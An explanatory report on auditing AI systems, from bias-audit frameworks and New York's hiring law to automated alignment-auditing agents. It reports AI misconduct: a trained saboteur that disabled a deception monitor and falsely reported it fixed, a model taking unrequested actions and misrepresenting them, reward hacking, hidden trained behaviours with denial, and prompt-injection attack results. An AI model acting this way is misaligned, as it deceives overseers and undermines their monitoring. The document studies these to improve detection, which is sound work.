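AuditMAI has three levels. The knowledge level is a reference library of audit questions, known risks, standards for documenting AI systems, and available tools and metrics. The process level sets out four steps for the auditor, and the architecture level provides a software service for each step.

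| Step | What the software service does |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Takes a description of the system and the goal of the audit, and suggests questions, risks and test cases from the library |
| Setup | Lists the records needed to answer the questions and the tools that can collect them |
| Collection | Stores the records while the system runs and links them in a common format |
| Analysis and reporting | Provides dashboards, ready-made and custom queries, and reports |

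On the health platform, an auditor might start with the question about consent, which the scoping service would suggest from the library. The setup service would identify the consent records and the analysis scripts as the evidence needed, and the collection service would link each study to the consent check that preceded it. The auditor could then ask for every study without such a check, and would have to find out whether each gap was a breach or a logging fault.

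The researchers have implemented and tested only part of the framework, in a prototype called AuditBox. They left a full evaluation to future work and do not appear to have published one since. They also acknowledge that their two projects may not be representative. AuditMAI is therefore good evidence of what some auditors need, but not yet evidence that auditors who use it reach better conclusions.

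The design also shows that collecting evidence involves judgement. Waltersdorfer and colleagues point out that recording everything is seldom feasible and can harm privacy, so someone has to choose what to record. The environmental agency recorded users' corrections to the system's suggestions. Without those records, an auditor could not have seen which facts the system kept getting wrong. Default metrics can also mislead. The researchers cite a World Privacy Forum finding that many popular fairness tools apply the American "four-fifths rule", an employment guideline that compares employers' selection rates for different groups. An auditor outside the United States would have to recognise that the rule might not apply.

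ETSI's specification later went further than AuditMAI by automating the comparison with a threshold. Other researchers have focused on the trail of evidence. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes records that let a reviewer start from one conclusion, see the evidence beneath it in order, and check that nobody has altered it. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) describes graphs that link each claim in a compliance argument to its evidence and record which model version drafted a passage and which human reviewer approved or changed it. These records identify the person who answers for each claim. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats auditability as a property of the system itself, including its design and the processes around it. An auditor cannot recover a log that the system never wrote, so developers have to plan for audits early.

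### The criterion audit

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the auditor's role. It proposes a "criterion audit", modelled on financial auditing, in which an independent outside auditor uses published criteria to determine whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard, and discloses at least part of the result. All the authors work for a company that sells such audits, so they have practical experience but also a commercial interest in the method.

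The authors first turn the legal text into criteria, which are conditions that an auditor can verify and that together are enough for compliance. For New York City's law on hiring software, they wrote 14 criteria with 38 sub-criteria, covering governance, risk assessment and differences in outcomes between demographic groups. The law explicitly requires only the analysis of outcomes. The authors added governance and risk assessment because they think a calculation is hard to trust if nobody at the company is responsible for bias or has considered where it might arise.

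Software could check some of the sub-criteria without help. One specifies which statistical test to use for samples of 30 or more and which for smaller ones. But 12 of the 38 require the company to justify a choice, such as which dataset it used or what it counted as a positive outcome. Software can easily confirm that a justification exists, but a person has to judge whether it is good.

One sub-criterion concerns the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. If the ratio falls below 0.8, the system can still pass, but the company has to explain why the group is at a disadvantage, and the auditor assesses the explanation.

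The company being audited asserts that it meets each criterion and submits evidence. Lam and colleagues call this indirect verification, because the company runs the tests and the auditor examines them. The alternative is direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests. Lam and colleagues prefer indirect verification partly because it is more efficient when a company has its own internal auditors, and partly because outside auditors who ran the tests would be judging their own work. They concede that direct assessment may protect better against auditors who approve whatever they receive.

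The audit then has five steps. Lam and colleagues do not discuss live evidence feeds, but we can infer from their description where one would help.

| Step | What the auditor does | What a live feed could and could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Learns how the system works through questionnaires or interviews | Could list current components and versions, but could not settle how the law applies to them |
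| Document review | Compares the submitted evidence with each criterion, asks for more if necessary and forms an initial opinion | Could supply recent results and flag missing records, but could not assess justifications |
| Verification | Checks that the evidence is true, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation, and forms a final opinion | Could repeat calculations and supply original logs, but could not reveal data that someone withheld from the feed |
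| Publication | Reports the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion | Could fill in the figures, but could not take responsibility for the opinion |
| Certification | Has the outcome recorded in a certificate | Could warn that the system has changed since the audit |

A live feed would help least with governance. One sub-criterion requires the people responsible for addressing bias to have real influence over changes to the product. A feed could show that their committee met every month, but an auditor would have to read the minutes or interview its members to learn whether anyone acted on its advice.

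### Materiality and the opinion

Before giving an opinion, the auditor has to decide whether the evidence is appropriate and sufficient. Lam and colleagues mention statistical tests as one way to do this, but give no formula for sample size. Financial auditors commonly test a sample and enlarge it if they find errors. Continuous software can often test every record, which removes sampling error. Testing every record does not remove errors in the records themselves or show that the metric was a good choice.

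The auditor also judges materiality, which is whether an error could change the decisions of people who rely on the report. Financial auditors often start with a percentage of profit or revenue, then consider the kind of error, since even a small sum can matter if it conceals fraud.

AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing leading AI companies, makes a lead auditor responsible for combining evidence that arrives at different intervals. It also calls for a consensus on which changes to a system are material. Until there is one, an automated alert can show that something has changed, but auditors will have to decide case by case whether the change matters.

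In financial auditing, the result is one of four opinions:

- Unqualified: the accounts are fair in all material respects.
- Qualified: they are fair except for a specific problem.
- Adverse: they are materially wrong as a whole.
- Disclaimer: the auditor could not obtain enough evidence and gives no opinion.

Lam and colleagues found no widely accepted set of outcomes like this for AI audits. The one exception they found in regulation was the EU's rules for auditing large online platforms, which set the outcomes as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". ETSI's three conformity statuses also lack an equivalent of the disclaimer, so a reader could not tell from the status alone that the evidence was inadequate.

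### Combining periodic audits with continuous software

Malta's technology regulator has tried to combine the two in a certification scheme, which Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Three of them held senior posts at the regulator, and the others worked at the University of Malta or the accounting firm KPMG. The scheme is voluntary unless another authority requires it. An approved auditor first examines whether the system works as its operator claims. Later audits, held every two years and after any material change, also use live data to check whether it still does.

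Between audits, the scheme relies on two pieces of software and a service provider. The "harness" monitors the system's inputs and outputs and responds when they go outside limits that the operator has disclosed. The "forensic node" records inputs, outputs and any data that help explain them, in real time and in a separate store. The "technical administrator", whom the operator appoints, must be able to stop the system or restore an earlier version if an authority or a court requires it.

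Ellul and colleagues argue that periodic audits and software that runs continuously complement each other. The software can detect a problem before it grows, and it leaves a record for the next auditor. The auditor checks that the software itself works, and may accept its results as proof that the operator has met a particular requirement. The paper gives no figures on how many faults the audits or the software have found, so its argument rests on how the system is designed.

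In 2021, they saw two obstacles to full automation but did not consider it impossible. Someone would have to turn requirements that need an auditor's interpretation into precise rules, and the requirements specified which behaviour to check for but not how to check it. ETSI's method is an attempt to remove both obstacles. Park and colleagues' doubts about models' judgement could also become less important as models improve. Accountability is a more durable reason to keep a human auditor, because people who rely on an audit opinion need someone who can explain it and bear the consequences if it is wrong.

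An auditor's opinion has little effect if nobody acts on it. In *Keeping AI in Check*, Brackmann proposes SCARPI, a process that continues past the auditor's conclusion. The organisation draws conclusions from its findings and plans how to correct the faults. If it then discovers a critical failure, such as unlawful discrimination, it must halt or roll back the system. A designated body, such as an ethics board or executive management, has the power to do this, and a new audit starts immediately. After the corrections, the organisation publishes a statement on what it has tested, what has improved and which biases it is still investigating. Brackmann has not yet tested the process in practice. Like the Maltese scheme, it gives the power to stop a system to someone other than the auditor, so the auditor does not end up managing the system under audit.

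### An exception in a credit-scoring system

A hypothetical lender uses a model to give loan applicants credit scores and approves everyone who scores above a fixed level. Its policy forbids the system from disadvantaging people born abroad. Every Monday, software divides the previous week's approval rate for foreign-born applicants by the rate for applicants born in the country. The lender has set a minimum of 0.80 for this ratio.

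One Monday, the software reports an exception. The lender approved 600 of 1,000 applicants born in the country (60%) but only 90 of 200 foreign-born applicants (45%). The ratio of the foreign-born approval rate to the native-born rate is 0.75.

The lender's internal auditor first considers whether the result is due to chance. With so few foreign-born applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.64 to 0.88, so a single week's result does not prove that the true ratio is below the minimum.

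The auditor then looks for a cause. The model and the pass mark have not changed, but in the logs the field for length of credit history has been blank unusually often for four weeks. A data engineer finds that a credit bureau renamed the field it uses for accounts held abroad. The lender's software does not recognise the new name, so it leaves the length of credit history blank, and the model treats a blank as no credit history.

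The auditor now extends the sample to all four weeks. The three earlier weeks each had a ratio of about 0.82 and passed. Over the whole period, the lender approved 60% of applicants born in the country (2,400 of 4,000) and 48% of those born abroad (384 of 800), so the ratio is exactly 0.80, which meets the minimum. When the auditor restores the missing histories and reruns the refused applications, 48 more foreign-born applicants pass, and no other decision changes. Without the fault, the ratio would have been 0.90.

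The auditor has to decide whether the fault is material. It affected only 1% of applicants, and the four-week ratio is within the limit. However, all 48 people affected belong to the group that the policy protects, and the lender refused them because of a data error linked to their having lived abroad. The auditor judges the fault material because anyone relying on the lender's statement that it follows its policy would want to know about it.

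The lender corrects the field name and offers the 48 applicants a new decision. In the quarterly report, the auditor gives a qualified opinion that the system complied with the policy except during those four weeks. If the lender had deleted the logs, the auditor might have had to issue a disclaimer instead. The auditor also records a finding that the weekly ratio passed three times while the fault was present, and recommends a separate check that counts blank fields.

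## The case for AI agents that investigate other AI systems

The lender's new check for blank fields will catch the credit-history fault if it happens again, but it won't catch a fault that nobody at the lender has thought of. Many alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, consider this the main weakness of fixed checks. They want AI agents to search for failures that nobody has foreseen. Most of these researchers work at AI companies, particularly Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, or at testing bodies such as the British government's AI Security Institute.

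Proponents' main argument is scale. When Anthropic released its auditing tool Petri in October 2025, it wrote that the volume and complexity of possible behaviours far exceed what researchers can test by hand. A general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions and run commands on a company's servers, and it may behave badly in only a few situations. A researcher can hold perhaps a few dozen probing conversations with it in a day, while an agent can hold hundreds at the same time.

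Tests of prompt injection suggest how much a fixed check can miss. In this kind of attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI system will read, such as an email, hoping the system will obey it. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic warned that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. (A system card is the report on a model's tests that its developer publishes at release.) On a benchmark of 1,804 known attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, and 0.3% in coding scenarios. Anthropic also tested the model with Shade, an automated attacker that the security company Gray Swan trains to improve through trial and error. With 200 attempts per scenario, Shade succeeded at least once in 31 of 40 coding scenarios, or 18 of 40 with Anthropic's injection detectors on.

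Shade had far more attempts, and it had practised on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, so a higher success rate is unsurprising. But the two tests also ranked the models differently. Fable 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 5 on the benchmark (1.0% against 4.8%) but worse against Shade, which succeeded in 9.3% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 and 2.7% on Opus 5. This may be partly because the benchmark also covers settings other than coding. Even so, a software company that chose by the benchmark alone would have picked the model that Shade attacked more successfully.

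### How an auditing agent works

Petri uses three models. The target is the model under test, the auditor invents situations and talks to the target, and the judge scores the transcripts. If the bank from the earlier example used Petri on its lending system, the audit would have six steps:

1. A person writes down a concern as a "seed instruction", for example: find out whether the system treats applicants worse after they mention parental leave.
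2. The auditor plans a situation. It might invent a branch employee who submits two almost identical applications and then asks for help with a refusal letter.
3. The auditor plays the employee and also imitates the software around the target. When the target tries to look up a lending rule, the auditor writes a plausible rule and returns it. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can go back a few turns and try something else.
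4. The auditor repeats this with many other seeds, often hundreds.
5. The judge reads each transcript and scores it on qualities such as deception or cooperation with misuse, though automated judges make mistakes too.
6. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores and decide whether the behaviour is real and how serious it is.

Automated auditing still relies on people for part of the work. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that its developers spend most of their seed-writing time thinking up behaviours and situations, drawing on real incidents, other research and colleagues' ideas. They then try rough versions on a few models, read the transcripts and revise the wording. When a seed was vague, the auditing agent tended to fill the gaps with implausible details, so the developers added names, places and background. The agent can therefore find a failure that nobody predicted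 in detail, but someone usually has to think of the general area first.

### Why a search score makes a poor threshold

The bank's nightly check runs the same 2,000 applications every time, so a large change in the result suggests the system has changed. An auditing agent writes new material in each run and follows up on whatever looks suspicious. Anyone can read the transcript of a failure it finds and see what happened, but finding no failure doesn't rule one out, because the agent may not have tried the right conversation.

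*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) measures how far Petri's scores depend on the material given to the auditor. The researchers tested coding agents for reward hacking, which in their study meant using an unintended workaround on an impossible task. They ran about 20 audits for each combination of auditor, target and setup, and judges scored the behaviour from 1 to 10. When the researchers gave the auditor records of the target's performance on a related benchmark, the average score rose for all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. When they gave it a real codebase for inspiration, the average fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another.

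The targets were the same throughout. Much of the rise seems to have come from the benchmark's abstract, which produced most of it even without any records. The extra material had no consistent effect on the study's other two behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions.

If a company set a limit of 3 for reward hacking, the same model could therefore pass or fail depending on what the auditor had read. For someone searching for failures, the higher score is more useful because it means the auditor has become better at provoking the behaviour. Anthropic also warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, since the absolute values depend on a largely arbitrary mix of seeds.

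The two methods work better one after the other. If an agent found that the bank's system recommended refusal more often after a mention of parental leave, the bank could write 200 pairs of applications that differ only in that detail. It could then add the pairs to the nightly run, with their own threshold, and use ETSI's method to monitor the risk.

### From the first agents to Petri 3.0

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three early agents in July 2025. One held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 behaviours trained into test models. Another wrote its own evaluations, 88% of which measured what they were supposed to. The third investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden goal. It could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools for inspecting the model's internal workings.

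The third agent had the hardest task. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the goal in only 13% of its attempts because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%, which is an argument for running investigations at scale.

Petri made this kind of search available to anyone. *Petri*, the post that introduced it, covered 14 leading models and 111 seed instructions. Version 2.0, in January 2026, had 181 seeds. Two auditor models each ran every seed once on each target, which gave 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored each transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores per target.

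Reading the transcripts from version 2.0 revealed a pattern in which xAI's Grok 4 took an action nobody had asked for, then misrepresented that action when the user questioned it. A fixed metric could have counted either behaviour separately, but it would have counted the combination only if someone had expected it.

Version 2.0 also showed how a change to the test can look like a change in the model. The developers made the scenarios more realistic by hiding opportunities for misconduct among ordinary details, and several models then took fewer unrequested actions. After reading the transcripts, the developers concluded that some models had probably missed or ignored the opportunity, so the lower score did not show that those models would have resisted it.

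In May 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of Petri and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, so that outsiders would see the results as neutral. Anthropic also connected Petri to Bloom, another of its open-source tools. Bloom assesses one chosen behaviour in much more depth than Petri, which is used to search broadly for problems, so Bloom suits auditors better once they know what to measure.

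The new version has an add-on called Dish, which Meridian Labs built with the AI Security Institute. In the standard version, the auditor invents the target's instructions and tools. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains that Dish runs the target inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code, with the product's own instructions and tool definitions. The audit therefore covers something closer to the complete system, although the auditor still makes up the results of most tool calls.

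### How often agents find what researchers have hidden

To measure how good an auditing agent is, researchers need models with known faults. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter users, some have a secret geopolitical loyalty, and some give nothing but praise to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers then trained all of them not to admit the behaviour.

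An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of a run it could make ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if an automated judge decided that any of them was right. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only talks to the target | 35.5% |
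| Text completion with a helper model | The target continues a piece of raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | The target writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | The target has to continue a reply that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Petri results | The agent reads the 50 most striking transcripts from an earlier Petri run | 30.9% |
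| Honesty steering | The tool adjusts the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three best setups, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers together. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The case about praise for Anthropic staff illustrates why variety helps. The target behaved normally unless the user seemed to work at Anthropic, and the agent usually had no reason to pretend to work there. When the agent had the target write messages as a user would, some began by mentioning a job at Anthropic. The agent sent these messages back to the target, saw it become suddenly enthusiastic, and worked out the rule.

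The results are fairly encouraging for outside auditors, because the best tools did not require access to the model's internals. Tools that required this access helped mainly with the easier targets. However, text completion and prefilling require more control over the model than an ordinary chat interface gives, so an outside auditor might still have to ask the developer for special access.

Petri scored low because its standard seeds mostly concern sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviours involved. With Petri's results, the agent found one of the behaviours, undue deference to users, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 runs with Petri's results, compared with 60 without them. Better seeds might have changed both results, but someone would have had to know which seeds to write.

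Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had created the fault. Text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours when targets had learned them from documents describing them and then had the milder training against confession. Its advantage largely disappeared when targets had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training. Nobody knows which of these artificial faults most resembles one that arises by accident, so the overall rate of 58% is hard to apply to a real model.

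Sheshadri and colleagues also found that good tools often failed to help the agent. Sometimes it used a productive tool five or ten times and then returned to ordinary chat, followed a false lead, or saw the hidden behaviour without recognising it as the answer. These are failures of judgement in a small model, and newer models may well do better.

Auditors may not always need to search through conversations. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) reports that slightly retraining a model can reveal hidden behaviours. The researchers used a small, fixed set of examples and did not need to know what triggered the behaviour. An auditor would need permission and the means to retrain a copy of the model. The method has worked in controlled settings, but the researchers say it still needs to be compared with other auditing methods.

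### A blind test of a real audit

AuditBench tested an experimental agent on small models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions for comparison. Anthropic's internal version of Petri then produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to identify them.

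The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance that the model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a program that monitors AI outputs for signs of deception. It made the detection functions return empty lists and reported that it had fixed the program.

The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had correctly flagged nearly all the individual examples of sabotage, but the software lost them when it combined thousands of transcripts. For example, if 2,080 transcripts score 2 out of 10 and 20 transcripts containing sabotage score 10, the average is 2.08. A threshold on the average would almost certainly miss the sabotage, but a person who sorted the transcripts by score would see all 20 at the top.

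This is a practical reason to keep humans involved, and it has little to do with accountability. It also suggests a simple improvement, reporting the worst transcripts alongside the average. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the agent would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released version of Sonnet 4.5, because the saboteurs' scores would then have stood out.

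The test was also easy because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The result is good evidence that the audit can catch a model that sabotages openly, but it does not show how well the audit would work against one that conceals its aims.

### Tests drawn from published norms

The seeds described so far came from researchers' worries, but a seed can also come from a published document. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how Claude should behave and why. OpenAI's Model Spec does the same for that company's models and includes rules on whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. Documents like these give auditors criteria that the developer itself has chosen.

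To test such a norm, an auditor looks for a situation in which it is hard to follow. For example, the Model Spec generally puts the instructions of the business that builds an application above those of its users. The auditor could have the target play a shop's assistant that has been told not to reveal a discount code, while a simulated user pleads, insists and finally claims to be the manager. The judge would receive the text of the norm and decide whether the target followed it. A second scenario should check for the opposite error, such as refusing to discuss discounts that the shop advertises.

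Checking some norms requires comparing two conversations. Claude's constitution, for example, includes the norm of behaving consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". An auditor could give the target the same task with and without signs of a test and compare the results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) finds that the company's latest system card lacks this comparison.

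The September system card does report a direct measurement of adherence to another published norm, Anthropic's Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may not do with Claude. Anthropic wrote 61 requests that break the policy, such as requests for malware, and 61 sensitive requests that the policy allows, such as testing a website for weaknesses. It gave the model each request ten times in Claude Code, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic may use in the released product. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, refused 90.3% of the forbidden requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. Opus 5 refused fewer forbidden requests (83.6%) and helped with slightly more permitted ones (99.7%).

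Both numbers are needed, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first. The test is closer to ETSI's method than to Petri, since the prompts are fixed and the Usage Policy is fairly clear about what it allows. A constitution is harder to test because it relies heavily on reasons and on weighing aims against each other. Two careful readers could disagree about whether a reply follows it, and an automated judge has to choose one reading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, nevertheless includes an assessment of adherence to the constitution.

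### New versions and live systems

Auditing agents have become a routine part of releasing a model, at least at Anthropic, which has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The audit of Mythos Preview involved 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, from the same website, adds that some sessions started from records of real use, including some in which a model had already behaved in a concerning way, so an incident in use can become a test for the next version.

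Repeating the audit lets Anthropic compare model versions. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic called the model its most aligned so far on this audit, with better scores than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on various measures. In the September system card, it reported that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5. Outside Anthropic, the AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Slater and colleagues also mention that Petri was used in an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

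In the terms of ETSI's specification, the only trigger for these audits is the arrival of a new model, so the bank's change in May would not have started one. Dish could examine the bank's complete system if someone adapted it, but it runs in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of the software), and someone has to start it. No developer or institute appears to have published an account of an agent that continuously audits a system in public use.

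Monitoring, in which software reviews records of real use, does run regularly. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended "offline" monitoring, which examines records after the event, to most of its staff's use of its most advanced agents. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the system. Such monitoring can find a failure that has already happened, while an auditing agent tries to provoke one that has not happened yet. Anthropic's monitoring also covers only use inside the company, so it gives a customer such as the bank no information about the bank's own system.

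Agents can also help after something has gone wrong. *How good are slop-vestigators* tests whether they can reconstruct an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board. The researchers took 38 findings from a report that human investigators had already published, then gave twelve models the wiki's records and up to two hours to write their own reports. The score depended mostly on how many of the 38 findings a report covered, and partly on how well its summary told the main story.

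Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 51.5%, although the software switched to an older model partway through some runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% when given ten minutes and 48.6% when given two hours. The scoring gives no credit for true findings that the human investigators missed, so it may understate what the agents achieved. Still, someone who relied on a single agent's report would probably have missed about half of what the human investigators found. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to trace the agents to an AI company, even when the researchers altered the records to point to Anthropic.

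## The case against relying on continuous checks

A finding from a script or an agent has no effect until somebody acts on it. Critics of auditing argue that an audit holds a company to account only if the auditor is independent, has enough standing to make the company answer, and can trigger consequences such as a fine or a lost certificate. Measuring more often provides none of these. If the bank's nightly exceptions went only to the manager who had approved the new lending rules, the bank might just have collected a year of records of the same gap between men and women.

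Most of these critics wrote about periodic audits, so much of their case applies to auditing in general. Having software do the checking strengthens some of their arguments and weakens others.

### Audit as ritual

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gave the argument its best-known form in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Power described how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors often could not judge the work itself, such as teaching or medical care, so they examined the organisation's own systems for controlling it. Organisations responded by producing records that auditors could check. Power called such audits rituals in the sense that they can reassure outsiders whether or not the work has improved.

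Lam and colleagues take up another of Power's ideas, the "regress of mistrust". When nobody can measure how well an audit works, people move their distrust from the company to the auditor, who then needs auditing too. Minkkinen and colleagues raise a technical version of the same problem when they worry about who checks the checking software.

Power's theory is a better source of questions than of evidence about continuous auditing. In *The audit society – second thoughts*, Power (2000) conceded that many claims in *The Audit Society* needed more empirical support but maintained that its arguments extend to other forms of monitoring. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, Power (2022) called for research into how the argument should change as digital surveillance spreads. Continuous auditing does avoid one of Power's original complaints, because a nightly test examines what the system recommends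 rather than only the paperwork around it.

Continuous auditing is more exposed than other AI audits to "audit washing", in which a company uses an audit to distract from a harm or excuse it. Lam and colleagues, who take the term from the legal scholars Goodman and Trehu, think the market for AI audits encourages this. Little prevents auditors from making their audits easy to pass, and a company can look for the auditor most likely to approve its system, a practice known in finance as opinion shopping. Auditing firms with strict rules on independence may lose business as a result. These problems affect every kind of AI audit, but under ETSI's method the company also chooses the thresholds and can advertise a live result all year.

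### New York's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best available test of the critics' case. Enacted in 2021 and applied since 5 July 2023, it was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

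The audit is annual, so it is not direct evidence of how well continuous auditing works. But its core is a calculation that a program could easily repeat every night. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing company, Eticas, built to automate compliance with the law.

The result is the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a job, and the tool advances 200 of the women and 300 of the men. The impact ratio is 20%/30%, or 0.67, for women and 1 for men. If the tool only scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

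The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.67 must publish the number, but this law allows the employer to keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination apply whatever the ratio. The familiar limit of 0.8 comes from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which federal agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. ETSI's method would at least require the employer to set a threshold and justify it.

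### What one number leaves out

Critics first argue that things that are easy to measure displace things that are not. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Nearly all covered only the groups that the law lists, although discrimination based on age, disability and pregnancy is also a long-standing problem in hiring. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave the harder matters to the auditor, including how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

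An impact ratio based on the median score can miss a large difference in interview rates. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and exactly half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, of whom 130 are men and 70 are women. The interview rates are 13% and 7%, which gives a ratio of 0.54. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the use of the median because employers set their own cut-offs.

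Repeating a calculation every night also does not supply missing data. Suppose a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 290 of 1,000 women, for an impact ratio of 0.97, but another 400 applicants did not state their sex. If all 400 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 290 out of 1,400, or 21%, and the ratio would be 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked data on the sex or race of some applicants. In their worst-case calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share below 0.8 would be 28%.

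Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell raise a more basic objection in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). They argue that under EU equality law, courts decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a difference matters and whether it is justified. A fixed threshold settles these questions before anyone knows the facts of the case. But they also propose a standard statistic that courts could use as evidence, so their objection to automating the verdict still allows the measurement to be automated.

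Annual audits share all these weaknesses, but continuous checks make the displacement worse in one respect. A script returns only the values someone configured it to measure, while a human auditor can add a paragraph about something no metric covers.

### When every result is a pass

The second step in the argument is that repeated passes discourage people from looking further. This is more of a problem for continuous auditing than for periodic auditing because continuous auditing produces many more passes. The lender's weekly ratio passed three times while a renamed data field was causing foreign-born applicants to be denied loans, and an auditor who had seen a year of passes would have had little reason to open the logs.

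The New York audits can't show how auditors react to a long run of passes, so this step is still mostly a plausible guess, but they do show that a pass can mean very little. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too little data from real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. With enough invented applicants, random scores give every group nearly the same rate, whatever the real tool does. Another audit based entirely on test data had a green, yellow and red dashboard, and every result was green. If the auditors had run either test automatically every night, it would probably have passed each time.

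One auditor also declared tools "passed" when most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool on any point.

Defenders of continuous auditing can rightly reply that a continuous record would expose neglect that annual reports hide. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found from 2023, only 13 had a successor in 2024. Some of the successors appeared to use data from the same period as the year before. Some employers or auditors erased the earlier report by posting the new one at the same web address. A missed year or a reused dataset would be easy to spot in the stored records that ETSI requires, though an outsider would still need permission to see them.

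### A finding without an enforcer

Third, a finding changes nothing unless someone enforces it. In New York, the first difficulty was learning whether any findings existed. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students search for audit reports and notices to candidates as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students checked 391 employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Gerchick and colleagues, who searched for much longer, found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

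These figures are not compliance rates, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of them the law covers. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' enquiries, 23 said it did not apply to them. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

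Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' result because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

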